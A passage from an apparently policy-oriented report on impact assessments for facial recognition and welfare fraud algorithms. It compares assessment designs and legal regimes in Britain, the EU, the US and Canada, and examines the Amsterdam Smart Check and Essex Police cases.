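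An impact assessment should consult the people affected and also describe plainly what happened to them. In 2018, after the army had driven out the Rohingya, Facebook hired consultants to assess the company's effect on human rights in Myanmar. They interviewed about 60 people there, but Data & Society points out that their report never used the word "refugee" or a common synonym. The report described harms to rights such as security and privacy, which made it harder to see what had happened to people.

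A redress plan should specify how people will learn of an error, whom they can contact, how quickly someone must reply, and who pays. Fast redress reduces c, and complaints reveal errors that the organisation would otherwise miss. Radiya-Dixit found no clear redress mechanism beyond ordinary complaints and court action in any of the three police trials.

The Council of Europe ranks responses to a harm from best to worst: avoiding it, reducing it, restoring people to their earlier situation, and compensating them. American environmental assessments are a useful model for the last two, because developers may have to set aside money in advance to repair the damage. If police forces and benefits agencies did the same, they would have a financial reason to reduce errors.

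### When to refuse, stop or reassess

Measurements don't prevent harm unless someone has decided which results would mean stopping the system. Rismani and colleagues found that most measures offer little guidance on this. It is best to set the conditions before deployment, because staff come to depend on a system once they use it. Before British police chiefs raised the face-search threshold in 2024, they could have agreed how many leads they would give up for a given cut in false matches. They could then have judged the forces' complaints against that standard.

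For example, a force might decide not to use a threshold unless the false positive rate is below 1% for every group. The laboratory's results would rule out 0.8, and also 0.85, where the rate for Black women was 1.2%. At 0.9 there were no false positives, but the test included only 60 Black women, so their true rate could be as high as 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take a test of about 300 Black women with no false positives. Setting the condition first therefore shows how large the test needs to be.

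The force might also pause searches if operators forward more than one in 20 false candidates in blind tests, or if it can't trace the outcome of nearly every search. These thresholds are only illustrations, and people who could be wrongly matched should have a say in setting the real ones.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends tracking errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints while a system is in use, and updating the assessment after any major change in the model, supplier or context. It also recommends identifying exit options before deployment. An organisation that has dismissed its investigators or tied itself to one supplier can't easily stop using the system, whatever conditions it has set.

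Publishing an assessment lets other people check it. The Metropolitan Police evaluated its live cameras for bias but did not release the results. South Wales Police reported no evidence of bias in its phone software but did not publish the demographic mix of the people in the test, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the test could have detected bias.

### Four designs compared

In May 2025 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/IEC 42005, a voluntary standard for AI impact assessments (ISO, 2025). It has much in common with the other three designs discussed here, but each of the four includes something the others largely omit.

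| Design | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data & Society | What triggers an assessment, who may carry it out, and an outside body that can impose consequences | Which harms to measure, and how |
| Council of Europe | Reversibility, whether to use AI at all, and a ranking of remedies | How to combine severity and probability, and how much risk is too much |
| ISO | A management process with limits for sensitive uses, internal approval and links to other assessments | No heading in its contents list for alternatives or redress |
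| Radiya-Dixit | Measured accuracy of human review, and group breakdowns of watchlists, people scanned and arrests | How severe each harm is, and systems other than police facial recognition |

ISO's standard is the easiest for a company to adopt because it fits into existing management procedures. According to *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, organisations should reassess a system when its use, its users or the law changes, and should specify who signs off each assessment. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse and the languages and places in which a system will operate, which matters for a scam filter that works well only in English. But a company could follow all this without anyone outside the company reviewing its assessments.

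A Data & Society report compares five older kinds of assessment, such as environmental and privacy assessments, and identifies ten components they share. It deliberately doesn't recommend any single way of arranging them, so a police force couldn't use it as a template.

The Council of Europe's non-binding guidance is more practical. It includes a triage stage so that organisations don't have to fully assess harmless systems. The Council published it in April 2026, before some of the supporting material on consultation was available.

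Radiya-Dixit's audit, the most specific of the four, has 41 yes/no questions, including whether the police set accuracy targets in advance, whether an independent ethics committee can veto the project, and whether whistleblowers have protection. The South Wales live camera trials scored 3 out of 41, the London trials 1, and the South Wales phone trial 7.

These scores reflect secrecy as well as bad practice, because an answer that the police haven't published counts as a "no". Each question also has the same weight, so keeping the watchlist up to date counts as much as offering redress. Radiya-Dixit supports a ban on police facial recognition in public places and says that a high score would not justify using it. But the questions are clear enough for a police force to dispute the answers by publishing its evidence.

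The designs work best in combination. An organisation could start with the Council's zero questions, measure what Radiya-Dixit measures, and use ISO's procedures for approval and review. It could then submit the result to the kind of outside body Data & Society describes. It would still have to estimate the number of people harmed in each group, because the Council leaves the method of calculation to its users and Radiya-Dixit's audit does not combine its separate measurements.

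### Objections

Critics may object that no single scale can measure a night in a cell, a lost home and the feeling of being watched. Data & Society gives the example of a study that Menlo Park, California, commissioned in 2016. The study expressed a proposed development's effects on schools, safety and jobs as changes to the city budget. Councillors could then compare the effects easily, but a budget figure doesn't show what a particular resident would lose.

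Assessors can avoid much of this problem by calculating H separately for days in custody, money lost and homes lost. They need to weigh harms on a common scale only when an option reduces one harm and increases another. In the earlier example, if police act on 20% of false lists, a force that chooses a threshold of 0.8 over 0.9 accepts 11 wrongful actions in exchange for about 710 extra identifications. It is implicitly treating one wrongful action as no worse than 64 lost identifications. If the force publishes that ratio, other people can challenge it.

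Averages can also hide rare but severe harm. Suppose police wrongly detain 11 people, ten of them for two days and one for 160 days, roughly as long as Angela Lipps spent in custody. The average is about 16 days, though nobody was detained for close to that long. An assessment should therefore report the worst plausible outcome and its likelihood alongside the average. The Council of Europe similarly says that assessors may consider grave harm to a few people as well as mild harm to many.

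A trial may not reveal the worst outcome. If one wrongful detention in 11 goes as badly as Lipps's did, a trial with 11 wrongful detentions has about a 35% chance of including no such case. Assessors should therefore also study cases from elsewhere and look for conditions that prolong detention. Out-of-state arrest warrants and the denial of bail both existed before Lipps's arrest, so an assessor could have identified them as risks.

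The assessor is often the organisation that wants to use the system. Data & Society argues that voluntary self-assessment isn't accountability, because the organisation both explains its conduct and judges the explanation. Oversight committees may not solve this problem. At meetings of the South Wales ethics committee, 63% of attendees were members of the police force. In London, the police didn't have to follow the ethics panel's recommendations.

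Outsiders can't do the whole job either, because the deployer holds the records and only the deployer can change how its staff work. Environmental assessment offers a compromise in which the developer pays for the study and a public agency decides whether the project can go ahead and can demand changes. Consultants may still soften their findings to win more work, so Data & Society suggests funding them in other ways, such as pooling money. Radiya-Dixit notes that a committee close to the police may have more influence but less independence. A regulator with a legal power to see the records and stop the system would have both influence and independence, though it would need enough staff to use that power.

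Secrecy is sometimes justified. A published watchlist would warn the people on it, and fraudsters could avoid the indicators that a benefits agency uses to pick claims. But publishing error rates, the number of wrongful stops or the match threshold wouldn't help a wanted person avoid recognition. Assessors can put the sensitive details in a confidential annex and publish the rest.

Fraud indicators are a harder case because the indicator itself may be the problem, as nationality was in the Dutch childcare benefits system, so someone outside the agency has to see the full list. A regulator in the United States offers a precedent: it required a company to file privacy assessments after a court settlement and kept them on behalf of the public. If an organisation won't show its evidence even to a regulator under those conditions, the regulator shouldn't count that evidence in favour of deployment.

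## What the law requires of police and other deployers

In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that a software company's secrecy about its training data might be understandable but did not discharge a police force's own duty to check for bias. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, had challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition. In its defence, the force relied on a statement from a manager at NEC, which makes its software. The manager wrote that NEC had trained the software on roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but that the exact make-up of the data was commercially sensitive.

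### The British equality duty

The public sector equality duty comes from section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. Public bodies must have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and promote equality, both before they adopt a policy and for as long as it runs. The duty does not cover the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The Act sets no format for recording compliance, but most public bodies write an equality impact assessment.

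South Wales Police wrote an equality impact assessment in April 2017, headed "Initial Assessment", and had not written another by the time of the appeal. Meanwhile it used its facial recognition cameras on about 50 occasions and scanned an estimated 500,000 faces, according to the Court of Appeal's press summary of *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020).

A lower court had been satisfied mainly because officers reviewed every match before anyone acted on it, and because a police constable had gone through the alerts and seen no bias. The Court of Appeal rejected both reasons, pointing out that people also make mistakes when they identify strangers and that checking individual matches doesn't show whether the software is biased.

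The constable had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, and 98.5% of the false ones involved people classed as "white north European". The other three or so involved people from other groups. These figures can't show whether the software was biased, because nobody knew the ethnic mix of the people who had walked past the cameras. If 1% of them came from other groups, those groups had a false alert rate almost one and a half times that of white north Europeans. If 5% did, their rate was less than a third as high. The force couldn't find out the real share, because it deleted unmatched faces at once to protect people's privacy. The judges accepted this, but said the software still needed testing.

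They also wrote that a trial deserves no extra leeway and that, if anything, a public body has more reason to gather information before and during one.

The judges saw no clear evidence that the software was biased, but the force broke the law by not trying to find out. The duty governs only how a public body reaches a decision. A force that investigates thoroughly, finds a gap in error rates and carries on may have complied, because the law lets it decide how much weight to give equality. Forces that went back to the lower face-search threshold in 2024 had to consider the effect on Black and Asian people, but this duty did not require them to reach a particular decision. Someone harmed by biased software can bring a separate discrimination claim, as the courier Pa Edrisa Manjang did against Uber Eats.

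Bridges won on two other points. The police had no clear rules about where they could use the cameras or whom they could put on a watchlist, which breached the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. British law also requires police to write a data protection impact assessment before they use personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. The force's assessment was deficient because it assumed that the cameras did not infringe Article 8.

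Bridges lost the argument that the cameras were disproportionate. The judges weighed the potentially great benefits against the minor effect on Bridges himself. The cameras had probably scanned his face and deleted the scan within moments. The judges' comparison leaves out the people whom officers stop by mistake. The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully but did not order it to do anything.

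### The challenge to London's cameras

In February 2024, live cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on a watchlist, and officers held Thompson for 30 minutes. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, later challenged the policy the Metropolitan Police adopted in September 2024. The High Court dismissed their claim on 21 April 2026, according to its summary of the judgment, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026).

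The policy allows live facial recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations such as major events, and where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires senior approval and a proportionality assessment for every deployment. The judges found that these rules corrected the faults in the South Wales policy.

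The claimants argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion, not that the cameras were disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty. The court therefore did not examine whether the force had done enough to check for unequal effects. According to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, the judges wrote that the risk of race discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted".

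The court also refused to admit expert reports on how much of London the cameras reached and how well they worked, because neither question was relevant to whether the policy was lawful. Both questions would be central to an impact assessment. The Metropolitan Police commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said after the ruling that the force's use of the cameras was lawful and had strong safeguards. That is fair on discretion and privacy, but the ruling is not evidence that the cameras treat racial groups equally. Starkey (2026) reported in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* on the day of the judgment that the decision was set to go to appeal.

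### The planned British framework

British police must also take account of a national code of practice on surveillance cameras, but a force that ignores it isn't liable for that alone. The Home Office's *Options assessment* calls the oversight of facial recognition a "patchwork" and names at least six bodies that share it.

On 4 November 2026 the government announced a replacement. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes specific legal powers and obligations for police and other public bodies, and a single independent body to monitor and enforce them. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds three details:

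- Police technologies will have to pass rigorous independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.
- Police may use facial recognition only when they believe wanted people could be in the area.
- In extreme cases, the new body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using a technology.

The government will also write a code of practice for the police, and a separate one for businesses such as shops.

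A legal requirement to test for bias would make explicit what the Court of Appeal inferred from a general duty. The Home Office describes its replacement software for retrospective searches, which forces can start to adopt in 2027, as "without bias", but the laboratory found gaps between groups at looser thresholds. Unless the law requires testing at the threshold officers use, a force could pass the test at one threshold and then search at a different one.

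Testing also wouldn't have detected the disparity in phone scans in South Wales, which arose from officers' choices. Restricting cameras to places where wanted people "could be present" might reduce exposure, but an officer could say that most city centres meet this condition.

Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner William Webster, whose office already oversees police cameras and biometrics, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). He also asked what tests of necessity and proportionality would apply, who would judge each technology, and whether the new body would have enough money and expertise. Gikay (2026), a legal academic, had proposed a single place where people could complain and seek a remedy, but the Home Office's announcement did not mention one.

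The Police Reform Bill would make the changes in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). In mid-November, Webster was still waiting for the government to present the bill to Parliament. Until it passes, the equality duty and data protection law still apply.

### The European Union's fundamental rights assessment

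The EU's AI Act specifies in more detail what a deployer must write down. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of many "high-risk" systems (text in the European Commission's *Article 27*). This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance.

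The list of high-risk systems includes many used in policing, border control, welfare decisions and biometric identification. It leaves out software that only confirms a person's claimed identity, and systems for detecting financial fraud. Cars fall under separate vehicle safety rules. A police face search or a welfare risk score like the Dutch one would therefore need an assessment, while a car's automatic brakes, a phone's face login and a messaging app's scam filter generally would not.

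The assessment has to describe:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system
- how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to those groups
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

Article 27 covers most of the steps from exposure to redress, but it doesn't require error rates for each group. The deployer must take account of what the system's maker discloses, and the maker has to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate". A police force could name Black women as an affected group and wrongful arrest as a risk without estimating how many of them its searches would wrongly flag. The article also doesn't require the deployer to compare alternatives or consult the people affected.

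Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, examine how well the assessment protects people who are vulnerable or belong to more than one disadvantaged group. They count 23 rights in the Act. Article 27 lists none of them, so each deployer has to work out which ones its system could affect.

The deployer sends its results to the national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act, on a standard form. The deployer may reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, including one by the system's maker, though a maker can't know whom a particular force will search for. The authority can exempt a deployer from this notification when it has approved the system urgently, for example to protect public security.

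Article 27 builds on data protection law, which already requires an assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people's rights at high risk. If that assessment covers one of the six items, the deployer doesn't have to repeat it. A data protection assessment normally goes to a regulator only if a high risk would remain, and the deployer doesn't have to publish it.

### What European police can keep from the public

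Public bodies must register their high-risk systems in an EU database, normally with a summary of the fundamental rights assessment. Entries for policing, migration and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Police have to enter only contact details and a link to the maker's entry for the system, not a summary of the assessment.

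A claimant's lawyer or a journalist could therefore read a summary of a welfare agency's assessment but not of a police force's. The regulator sees the full police assessment, so a good assessment can still make a difference if the regulator has the staff to read it.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an intelligence agency lends such a system to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use. Outsiders may struggle to tell when this has happened.

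### The delay to December 2027

Article 27 was due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) enacted it in July 2026. The regulation's stated reason is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The new date for high-risk systems in areas such as law enforcement is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review.

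The rules may take longer to apply to systems already in use. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, so a force that installs software before the new rules start could have years to comply.

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing child, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. For these uses, national law must permit it, a judge or independent authority must authorise it, and the force must have completed a fundamental rights assessment. Police in the EU who use live facial recognition must therefore already carry out this assessment, while those who run only retrospective searches mainly have to comply with data protection law.

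The same regulation also makes bias easier to measure. Data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which made it legally risky for agencies to compare error rates between groups. The AI Act originally allowed only the makers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment extends this to deployers, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. A benefits agency can now check whether its risk score wrongly flags one ethnic group more often than others, although Article 27 will not require this.

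### American federal agencies

In the United States, the main federal rules come from the White House budget office, OMB. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists civil liberties, privacy, health, and access to housing, credit and government programmes among the areas covered.

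Having a person in the loop doesn't by itself exempt a system, but an agency could still argue that the output was only one factor among several. For the Border Patrol's analysis of drivers' routes, much would depend on whether an alert counts as a principal basis for stopping a car.

Agencies must test a high-impact system before using it, complete an impact assessment focused on "privacy, civil rights, and civil liberties", and monitor the system for harmful effects. The memorandum also requires human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Discrimination falls under civil rights, but each agency decides how to look for it. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, which this one replaced, explicitly required agencies to identify and mitigate algorithmic discrimination.

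Agencies had 365 days to document these practices, so the deadline passed in April 2026. If a system doesn't comply, the agency has to safely stop using it or get a waiver. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any requirement, but has to publish the waiver and report it to OMB, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. The memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish their assessments, so an outsider can more easily find out that an agency skipped an assessment than read one.

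In the United States, small, time-limited pilots can be exempt from the minimum practices under certain conditions. The English Court of Appeal took the opposite view in the Bridges case. The American approach makes it easier to find out whether a system works, but people wrongly flagged during a pilot are harmed as much as they would be in full deployment.

The memorandum excludes national security systems and binds only federal agencies. It would not have applied to the Fargo police who had Angela Lipps arrested or to the New York detectives in the Trevis Williams case.

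### New York City

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act of 2020 requires the police department to publish an "impact and use policy" for its surveillance technologies. The department must post a draft at least 90 days before it starts using a new technology, then give the public 45 days to comment. It sends the final version to the mayor and the city council and posts it on its website. The police inspector general audits compliance.

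Each policy has to cover the technology's capabilities, the rules for its use, data retention, access by outside bodies, and training. It must also describe any potentially disparate impact on groups that the city's human rights law protects, such as racial and religious minorities.

That section of the 2020 law is weaker than it looks because it requires the department to report the disparate impact of its policy, rather than of the technology. A policy that tells officers to treat everyone alike may have no disparate impact on paper, even when the software produces more false matches for Black faces. The law also sets no method or minimum evidence, so the department can respond without giving any numbers.

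In 2025 the council amended the law to require the department to write a separate policy for each distinct technology and name the outside bodies that receive its data. Previously, one policy for a whole category could cover several tools with quite different error rates. Companion laws require regular audits of the department's face searches and entitle the inspector general to a list of its surveillance tools.

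New York publishes more than the EU will require its police to publish, but the New York law gives nobody outside the police department the power to reject a technology. The council can object to a policy, hold a hearing or cut the budget. The law also covers only the police, so it does not apply to a fraud score used by the city's welfare agency.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, requires federal departments to score the impact of software they use to make or support administrative decisions about people. Before a system goes live, the department answers roughly a hundred questions on matters such as the people affected, the data and whether the effects are reversible. The answers produce a percentage score, which places the system in one of four levels.

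| Level | Score | Expected effect on people | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software may decide alone |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term, probably reversible | Software may decide alone |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting, hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Over 75% | Very high, permanent | A person makes the final decision |

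Systems at higher levels must also meet stricter requirements, such as outside expert review. Departments must test their data and model for unintended bias before launch, publish the completed questionnaire online and update it when the system changes. The Treasury Board revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to make older systems comply.

The Canadian method bases the safeguards on the stakes, including whether anyone can undo the harm, and lets outsiders check the answers. But the department scores its own system, and a single overall score can't show whether one group bears most of the harm.

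The scoring also rewards safeguards in a questionable way, by cutting a system's impact score by 15% if the department earns at least 80% of the available points for reducing risk. A system that starts at 55% would then drop from Level III to Level II, where software can make decisions without a person. Good documentation can therefore remove the requirement for human judgement, even though the decisions affect people just as much.

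The directive doesn't cover national security systems or provincial and municipal police. Even for the federal police, it is doubtful whether a face match used as an investigative lead counts as an administrative decision, the way refusing someone a benefit clearly does.

### What each regime demands and leaves out

| Regime | What it demands | What it leaves out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
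| British equality duty | Public bodies must look for unequal effects before and during use | A set format, a limit on bias, the intelligence agencies | In force |
| Planned British framework | Independent bias tests, and a regulator that can seek injunctions | Details of necessity tests, funding and redress | Not yet law |
| EU Article 27 | A six-part assessment for the regulator, naming affected groups and risks | Error rates by group, alternatives, public access to police results, national security | Starts December 2027, but already a condition for live police face recognition |
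| US memorandum M-25-21 | Testing, an impact assessment and monitoring for high-impact federal AI | State and local police, publication of assessments, national security systems | Deadline passed in April 2026 |
| New York City | A public policy for each police technology, with a section on disparate impact | Evidence standards, outside approval, other city agencies | In force, amended in 2025 |
| Canada | A published, scored questionnaire and bias testing, with safeguards that rise with the score | Harm to each group, local police, national security systems | In force, revised in 2025 |

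## Whether assessments have changed what is deployed

A police force or benefits agency can write every document the law requires and still run the same system. The public record is detailed enough to check what assessment changed for five systems. Amsterdam cancelled its system, Essex Police paused theirs for about seven months, and the other three stayed in use.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every application for welfare benefits and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to do the first screening instead. Officials wanted fewer investigations, with more of them turning up errors, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside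 Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its developers trained it on 3,400 past investigations. City staff wrote data protection and human rights assessments, and the consultancy Deloitte and the city's data protection officer approved the project.

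The city also presented its plan in autumn 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the developers to use fewer variables and drop age. In March 2022, however, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm was "disproportionate", but the city went ahead with the experiment.

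Before using the model on anyone, the city tested it. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
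| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the second row, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Non-Dutch applicants did about 30% worse on that measure. An honest applicant would care more about the third row, the false positive rate, where the gap was about 70%. Dutch applicants did worse in the last row, because flags on them were wrong more often. As with the COMPAS scores, no developer can equalise all of these measures when the groups have different base rates.

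The model also wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city then ran the same check on its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the past cases used to train it. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had deserved investigation and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. The model then wrongly flagged the two groups about equally often. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might still treat some groups, such as migrant women, unfairly. Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had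 widened a gap between parents and other applicants that the city had not checked.

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly better at picking the right ones. The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flag only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have prevented the extra investigations, but the change in the direction of the bias is harder to explain.

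Chance may explain part of the 22% gap. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 80 men and 98 women. A gap that large would occur about one time in six even if the model treated men and women alike. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the figure would be about one in 30. The pilot may therefore have been too small to show whether the model was biased against women. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

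The team wanted about 12 more months, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

One reading is that the process worked, because the city found a bias, corrected it, found another under real conditions and stopped after 1,600 applications. Another is that the city spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, to reach the conclusion that the recipients had given it in March 2022. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, recalled talking with a colleague about hiring more people to talk to residents instead.

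Both readings are partly right. The recipients expected discrimination, but nobody could have known which groups the model would disadvantage, or measured the caseworkers' bias, without testing. The spending was also reasonable, since the projected savings would have repaid it in about three months. But the city could have worked out the recipients' point about proportion in 2021, without a test. If caseworkers flag about 7% of applicants and are wrong about slightly more than half of them, even a perfect model would have spared only around 60 of the 1,600 applicants a needless investigation.

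Stopping Smart Check also returned the first screening to caseworkers, whose decisions the city had found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The city's public register entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as fairer and more accurate than staff, without giving the pilot's results.

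### The Essex pause

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. By August 2025 its cameras had scanned about 2.6 million faces. Before the first deployment, the force accepted American test results from 2022 that the supplier had provided, and ran a two-day trial with its own officers.

Big Brother Watch obtained an early version of Essex Police's equality assessment, which experts called "incoherent", according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The assessment relied on tests of algorithms from companies other than the force's supplier. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the 0.6 threshold it cited as fair came from a test of the NEC software that London's police use.

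*Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) is the current version, written by Detective Superintendent Stephen Jennings, who also authorises the deployments. It describes four false alerts. In October 2024 the system mistook a passer-by in Southend for someone on the watchlist because the watchlist picture was a thumbnail. The supplier changed the software to reject such pictures, which Jennings writes "will prevent a repeat". On 18 August 2025 another tiny picture got through and caused a false alert, and two more followed within eight days. The last, on 26 August, involved a large picture of a missing child in profile. The match scored 75 out of 100, far above the force's threshold of 55, so no plausible threshold would have stopped it. The force suspended deployments the same day.

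Accounts differ on why Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition (LFR). Jennings points first to the false alerts. Essex Police's later account of the tests mentions only a University of Cambridge study the force had commissioned. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* attributes the pause to an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. The audit is the least likely reason, because the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) says that Essex had already paused over possible accuracy and bias risks. The other two explanations could both be true, since the force probably had the Cambridge results by late August.

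In the Cambridge study, 188 actors walked past police cameras in Chelmsford. At the threshold of 55, the system identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist. It identified men more often than women, and Black people more often than White people by about ten percentage points. The racial gap is in false negatives, so it doesn't directly harm innocent passers-by, but it makes a Black offender more likely to be arrested than a White offender for the same crime.

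Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that four of the six people the system misidentified in the study were Black, although only one in four of the actors was. If errors were unrelated to race, at least four of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. In its own summaries, the force says that the researchers found no disparity in false identifications. The errors may have occurred mostly at lower thresholds than the one the force uses, since the researchers thought it could safely lower its threshold, but an equality assessment should still have mentioned them.

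The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes a second test, on video recorded in 2022. At a threshold of 55, the software identified 94% of Black men on the watchlist and 86% of White men, a difference the laboratory did not find statistically significant. The gaps in the two studies are similar, at eight and ten percentage points, although the force treated the studies as giving different answers. The studies differ far more in the overall share of people identified. The laboratory's figure was 89%, perhaps because its video was recorded on bright, sunny days.

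The laboratory judged the software inequitable at a threshold of 50 with 18,000 people on the watchlist, because false alerts differed significantly between groups. That makes the lower threshold suggested by the Cambridge researchers look risky. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), an independent ethics committee advised the force to take both studies into account, ask both teams together why their results differed, and plan regular tests.

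The force kept the threshold at 55 on the advice of the police chief scientific adviser, raised its minimum picture quality, and promised quarterly checks of alerts by age, gender and ethnicity. It resumed deployments in April 2026. In the first 22 deployments, the cameras scanned 353,000 faces, leading to 173 alerts and 57 arrests, with no false alerts, according to a company announcement. This is little evidence of whether the changes worked, because at the old rate of four false alerts in 2.6 million faces, the force would have had a better than even chance of none in 353,000.

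The cameras now produce about three and a half times as many alerts per face as before the pause. Around a third of alerts led to an arrest in both periods, so the extra alerts seem to be as useful as the earlier ones. But Essex does not routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so if its quarterly checks find more alerts for one group, the force will struggle to tell whether the software or the watchlist is responsible. The supplier has also adjusted the algorithm since the Cambridge study, so the published results may not describe the version in use.

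Essex Police had run a two-day trial of its facial recognition system, which Big Brother Watch overlooked when it said the force had deployed a system it "had not even tested". But independent results at the force's threshold came only about a year after the first deployment. The assessment changed how the force uses the cameras, after they had scanned 2.6 million faces.

### The Police National Database and the regulator's audits

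Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the national database's search software made more false matches for some groups. They raised the threshold for a match, but the change lasted about a month. The ICO did not hear of the bias until late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called the delay disappointing, given the regulator's "regular engagement" with the Home Office and police.

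The limited duty to consult the regulator may partly explain why police did not tell it about the bias, since those who trusted their human checks could conclude that no high risk remained to report. The people who knew about the bias and those who wanted more leads all worked in or for policing, and nobody outside had the information needed to object.

The ICO has published audits of five police forces. Keaney said in August 2026 that compliance was inconsistent and "significant improvements are still needed" (Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*). Forces did better on live facial recognition than on retrospective searches. The ICO wants them to improve training and senior oversight, record where images come from and who receives them, stop keeping images too long, and check their systems for accuracy and bias.

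It made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer. Outsiders may find it hard to tell what the forces did next. Computer Weekly noted that the published summary of an audit of South Wales and Gwent police gave each recommendation's priority but not its details.

The ICO's audits grade data protection, not fairness. The ICO gave Essex Police a "reasonable" rating for live facial recognition while the cameras were switched off because of possible bias. A good rating therefore doesn't show that a system treats groups equally. The ICO says all forces should routinely test for bias, including bias from the make-up of watchlists.

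### What New York's police wrote about disparate impact

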